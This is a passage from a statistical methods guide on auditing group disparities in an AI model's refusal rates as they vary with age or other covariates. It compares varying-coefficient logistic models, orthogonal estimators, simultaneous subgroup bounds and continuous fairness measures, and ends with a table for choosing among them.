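Here t is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and z is another covariate, such as request length in words. The log odds ratio, β₁ + β₃x, is linear in x, and every failure in the sample helps estimate its two coefficients. The model assumes that an extra word changes the log odds of failure by the same amount at every age and in both groups.

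A linear model also gives estimates where the data are uninformative. Liu and colleagues reanalyse a study of how the timing of presidential elections affects the number of parties in legislative elections, and how that effect varies with the number of presidential candidates. In 59% of the observations there were no candidates, and timing did not vary among these, so they contain no information about its effect. The linear model still produced an estimate there, while the intervals from a kernel method became very wide.

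To check linearity, they recommend dividing x into about three bins, fitting a separate line in each and comparing the estimates at the bins' medians. In the election data, the bins gave a significant negative effect at three to four candidates, whereas the kernel method gave one between about 0.5 and 2. Both results contradict the straight line, but they imply different shapes for the effect.

A *varying-coefficient model* lets the gap follow a smooth curve:

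log odds of failure = f(x) + g(x)t + γz

The curve g(x) is the log odds ratio at x between users with the same z. *Application of the varying coefficient model*, a study of smoking in Italy, uses the same mixture of constant and varying coefficients, with time in place of x. Liu and colleagues fit a version for continuous outcomes by running a weighted regression around each value of x. For failures, an auditor would run a kernel-weighted logistic regression instead. Giving each group its own local slope removes most of the confounding within the window, which produced a bias of 0.16 in an earlier example. The slopes can't produce negative probabilities because the model works on the log-odds scale.

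Liu and colleagues let γ vary with x as well. When failures are rare, a constant γ is probably better, because all 30 refusals in the worked example can help estimate it, whereas a single window contains fewer than nine. Liu and colleagues also make the window's width inversely proportional to the square root of the density of users. Where users are a quarter as dense, the window is twice as wide, so the local sample size falls by half rather than by the three quarters it would with a fixed width.

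This model is wrong when the gap depends on z. If group B gets extra refusals only for long requests, g(x) combines a large gap for long requests with no gap for short ones. The model also needs failures from both groups near x, or Firth's penalty to keep the estimates finite.

The additive model in Hui and Geenens's simulations can also use a smooth curve for each extra covariate in place of γz. It still assumes that the covariates' effects add up on the log-odds scale, so it would miss the audited model's tendency to refuse long requests only from older users.

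Software for additive models, such as the R package flexOR by Azevedo, Meira-Machado and Araújo, can produce a different "odds ratio curve", which compares people at one value of a covariate with people at a reference value. It does not measure the gap between two groups. In the package's diabetes example, the log odds ratio at a body mass index of 50 is 1.05, so the odds of diabetes are 2.9 times as high as at the reference value of 40. The interval has no width at 40 because the curve compares that value with itself.

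### Orthogonal learning

All these regressions can go wrong if the covariates interact in ways the auditor did not foresee. Ge and Díaz leave the interactions to machine learning, in two stages:

1. Split the sample in half. In one half, estimate three quantities for any combination of covariates: the risk of failure in group B (p_B), the risk in group A (p_A), and the probability that a user belongs to group B (e).
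2. In the other half, use these estimates to calculate a *pseudo-outcome* for each user.
3. Regress the pseudo-outcomes on the covariates. The fitted values estimate the log odds ratio.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

With Y equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the pseudo-outcome is

φ = log OR̂ + t(Y − p_B) / [e p_B(1 − p_B)] − (1 − t)(Y − p_A) / [(1 − e) p_A(1 − p_A)]

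The term log OR̂ is the log odds ratio implied by the estimated risks. The next term applies only to users in group B and corrects it by the difference between the observed outcome and the estimated risk. Dividing by p_B(1 − p_B) converts an error in probability into an error in log odds, and dividing by e compensates for only some similar users belonging to B. The last term does the same for group A, with a minus sign because the log odds ratio subtracts A's log odds. Regressing φ on x alone, as Liu and colleagues do with a similar quantity for risk differences, would give the adjusted curve.

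The method is *orthogonal*, meaning that small errors in the estimated risks and probabilities have almost no effect on the average of φ, because only their products and squares remain. When the failure rate is 1 or 2%, however, the errors may not be small. In the table, the true risks are 2% in B and 1% in A, and p_B and e are estimated perfectly.

| Estimated risk in A | Odds ratio from the estimated risks | Odds ratio after the correction |
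|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 2.25 | 2.01 |
| 0.5% | 4.06 | 1.49 |
| 0.2% | 10.2 | 0.19 |

The true odds ratio is 2.02. The correction works very well in the first row, but in the last row it overshoots so far that the gap appears to reverse. Knowing e is not enough to correct the odds ratio, whereas an equivalent correction for risk differences would be exact in all three rows because it requires only that either e or the risks be right.

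Rare failures also give φ a few extreme values. If the groups are equally common and all the estimates are correct, an answered request has a φ of −1.3 in group B and 2.7 in group A. A refusal has a φ of 101 in B and −199 in A. These average to the correct 0.70, but a few refusals dominate the second regression. If the estimated risk in A fell to 0.1% for some kind of user, one refusal there would have a φ of about −2,000. The variance of φ is 304 per user, the same as the kernel estimator's variance per local observation, so machine learning does not make up for having few refusals.

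Two remedies seem worth trying, though no evidence from audits supports either. Outcome-dependent sampling doesn't change the conditional odds ratio, so the auditor could keep every refusal and only one in 50 answered requests. Failures would then be common in the sample, and the corrected odds ratio in the table's middle row would be 1.75 instead of 1.49. In the first section's audit of 8,000 requests, sampling this way would raise the standard error by almost 30%. Alternatively, the auditor could estimate the risk difference, where a single refusal counts for about 2 or −2. This gains almost no statistical power, but it avoids dividing by a tiny estimated probability.

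### How well the orthogonal estimator performs

Ge and Díaz generated 600 artificial populations with five binary covariates and one numerical one, and drew 100 samples of each size from each population. The table gives the median mean squared error of the log odds ratio for populations with complex interactions. "Logistic" means a regression without interaction terms, which assumes a constant odds ratio.

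| True odds ratio | Sample size | Logistic | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies a lot | 2,000 | 0.744 | 0.393 |
| Varies a lot | 200 | 0.884 | 1.801 |
| Varies little | 2,000 | 0.085 | 0.139 |
| Varies little | 200 | 0.202 | 1.455 |

The orthogonal estimator had the lowest error only when the odds ratio varied a lot and the sample was large. In that case, almost all of logistic regression's error was bias, which more data would not remove. In the other three rows, a simpler machine-learning method had the lowest error. It predicts both groups' risks with SuperLearner, a weighted combination of several algorithms, and calculates the odds ratio directly from those risks. Ge and Díaz recommend this method as the default when the setting is uncertain.

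Even the 0.393 means that the estimated odds ratio is typically off by a factor of 1.9. Failures in the simulation were also far more common than wrongful refusals usually are. The simulation kept every risk between 5% and 95% and forced the estimates into the same range. An auditor who copied that setting would raise estimated risks of 1% and 2% to 5%, and the corrected odds ratio would average 1.23 instead of 2.02. A refusal audit would probably need tens of thousands of requests to provide as much information as the simulation's larger samples.

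Ge and Díaz also applied the method to 6,632 American adults, of whom 53.5% were physically active and 26.6% had trouble sleeping. Logistic regression gave a constant log odds ratio of about 0.05, so activity appeared slightly harmful for everyone. The flexible methods gave estimates that varied widely between people. Ge and Díaz then used held-out data to estimate how many people would have trouble sleeping if activity were recommended only to those with a negative estimated log odds ratio. The share was 15.1% using the orthogonal estimator. It was 25.9% using logistic regression, because the estimate was positive for everyone and activity would be recommended to nobody. If everyone were active, it would be 29.1%.

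These figures are hard to believe. Choosing who exercises could lower the rate of sleep trouble from 25.9% and 29.1% to 15.1% only if activity raised or lowered a person's risk by at least 25 percentage points on average. Some of the variation is probably noise or confounding, since people who sleep badly may exercise less. The study shows that the method can find much more variation than logistic regression, but not that the variation is real.

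### Auditing many subgroups at once

An auditor may care more about whether any group of users fares unacceptably badly than about the shape of a curve. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) defines a group's disparity as its average error minus a target, such as the average error for all users. The groups can overlap, and there can be infinitely many of them, such as every possible age range, if the collection is not too complex.

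Their bootstrap resamples the whole data set and records the largest deviation over all the groups, much as the bootstrap for a simultaneous band records the largest deviation along a curve. Scaling the deviations by group size keeps tiny groups from making every bound too wide to be useful. In large samples, the bounds hold for all groups at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. One example used 4,000 observations to bound how often prediction intervals contained the true value within each of 1,275 ranges of a continuous covariate. The intervals were meant to contain it 90% of the time, and the lower bound was at least 80.2% for every range of length 1.

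Small samples are less reliable. In a simulation, bounds with nominal 90% coverage held for all groups in 81% to 84% of samples of 100 or 200 observations, and in 88% of samples of 1,600. The bounds could certify 15% of acceptable ranges at 100 observations and 74% at 1,600. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also notes that very small subgroups remain statistically uncertain.

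Cherian and Candès also offer a less strict procedure that flags groups and limits the expected share of false flags. With that limit set at 10%, it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 in the COMPAS data as having a false-alarm rate at least 5 percentage points above average.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bootstrap with a likelihood calculated from reweighted observations. In the paper's simulations, 95% regions from this method contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. With two groups, the bootstrap's coverage stayed close to 90% at every sample size. Joining two one-sided 95% bounds would give about that coverage, so the comparison may understate how well the bootstrap can do.

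A greater problem is that they issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data fail to show a disparity. With 8 refusals among 400 requests from group B and 4 among 400 from group A, the 95% interval for the risk difference runs from −0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The interval contains zero, so the model would pass, even though B's risk could be nearly three points higher. A developer could therefore earn the certificate by collecting little data. Cherian and Candès certify a group only when its bound is within a stated tolerance, so developers benefit from collecting more data.

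In October 2026, Tang and colleagues also adopted tolerances, but they used "certification" to mean proof of a *violation*, so an auditor who reports a certificate should say what it certifies. Tang and colleagues also added more sensitive screening tests, which give early warnings but accept more false alarms near the tolerance.

Subgroup bounds can support a statement that no listed group exceeds a tolerance, which a curve for two groups cannot. They also avoid smoothing bias. But they compare each group with a common target rather than comparing A with B at the same age. If the model fails older users more often in both groups, the bounds can flag older users in both even when OR(x) is 1 at every age. A curve is better for showing where the gap between two groups widens or reverses.

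### Measures for continuous sensitive attributes

Some fairness measures treat a continuous variable, such as age or income, as the protected attribute. Most of them measure how strongly a model's predictions depend on that attribute (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2026, *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*). One is *generalized demographic parity*, the average distance between the mean prediction at each value of the attribute and the overall mean (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025, *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*). Kernel smoothing can estimate it without dividing the attribute into bins.

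When applied to failures, this measure does not use groups A and B. Suppose half the users are young and half are old, with equal numbers from each group at both ages. If the model refuses 1% of young users and 3% of old users regardless of group, the measure is one percentage point, while OR(x) is 1 at both ages. If the model instead refuses 2% of B and 1% of A among the young, and the reverse among the old, the measure is zero, while OR(x) falls from 2.02 among the young to 0.495 among the old. An auditor concerned about age discrimination therefore needs the measure, and one concerned about whether the gap between A and B changes with age needs the OR(x) curve.

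### Which method to use

The table assumes groups of equal size and an odds ratio of about 2. Its limits of 75 and 250 failures come from the earlier power calculation, where 75 applies to an odds ratio estimated from the whole sample and 250 to one estimated from a window holding 28% of it. The other limits are judgements, and no study has tested the table as a whole. Public claims should be based on data not used in the exploration.

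| Failures | Other covariates | Purpose | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | Any number | Any | Both risks and one Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio | The data may not reveal even an overall gap |
| 75 to 250 | None | Exploration | Kernel curve, left blank where failures are scarce | It can suggest shapes that a straight line would miss |
| 75 to 250 | One to three | Confirmation | Logistic regression with one interaction | All the failures help to estimate two numbers |
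| 75 to 250 | One to three | Public claim | One adjusted odds ratio and both risks | A claim about change would rest on too few failures |
| Over 250 | None | Confirmation | Amended kernel curve with a simultaneous band | It assumes no particular shape and allows for looking along the whole curve |
| Over 250 | One to five | Exploration or confirmation | Varying-coefficient logistic model with a constant γ | It adjusts for the covariates without shrinking the window |
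| Over 250 | One to five | Public claim of a reversal | Adjusted odds ratios in regions fixed in advance, with Gail and Simon's test | It requires strong evidence in both directions |
| Over 250, spread across the groups | Many overlapping groups | Public claim that no group exceeds a tolerance | Simultaneous bounds from Cherian and Candès | The guarantee covers every group at once |
| Thousands, at rates above 5% | Many, with interactions | Exploration or confirmation | SuperLearner and the orthogonal estimator, compared | They can find interactions that nobody specified |
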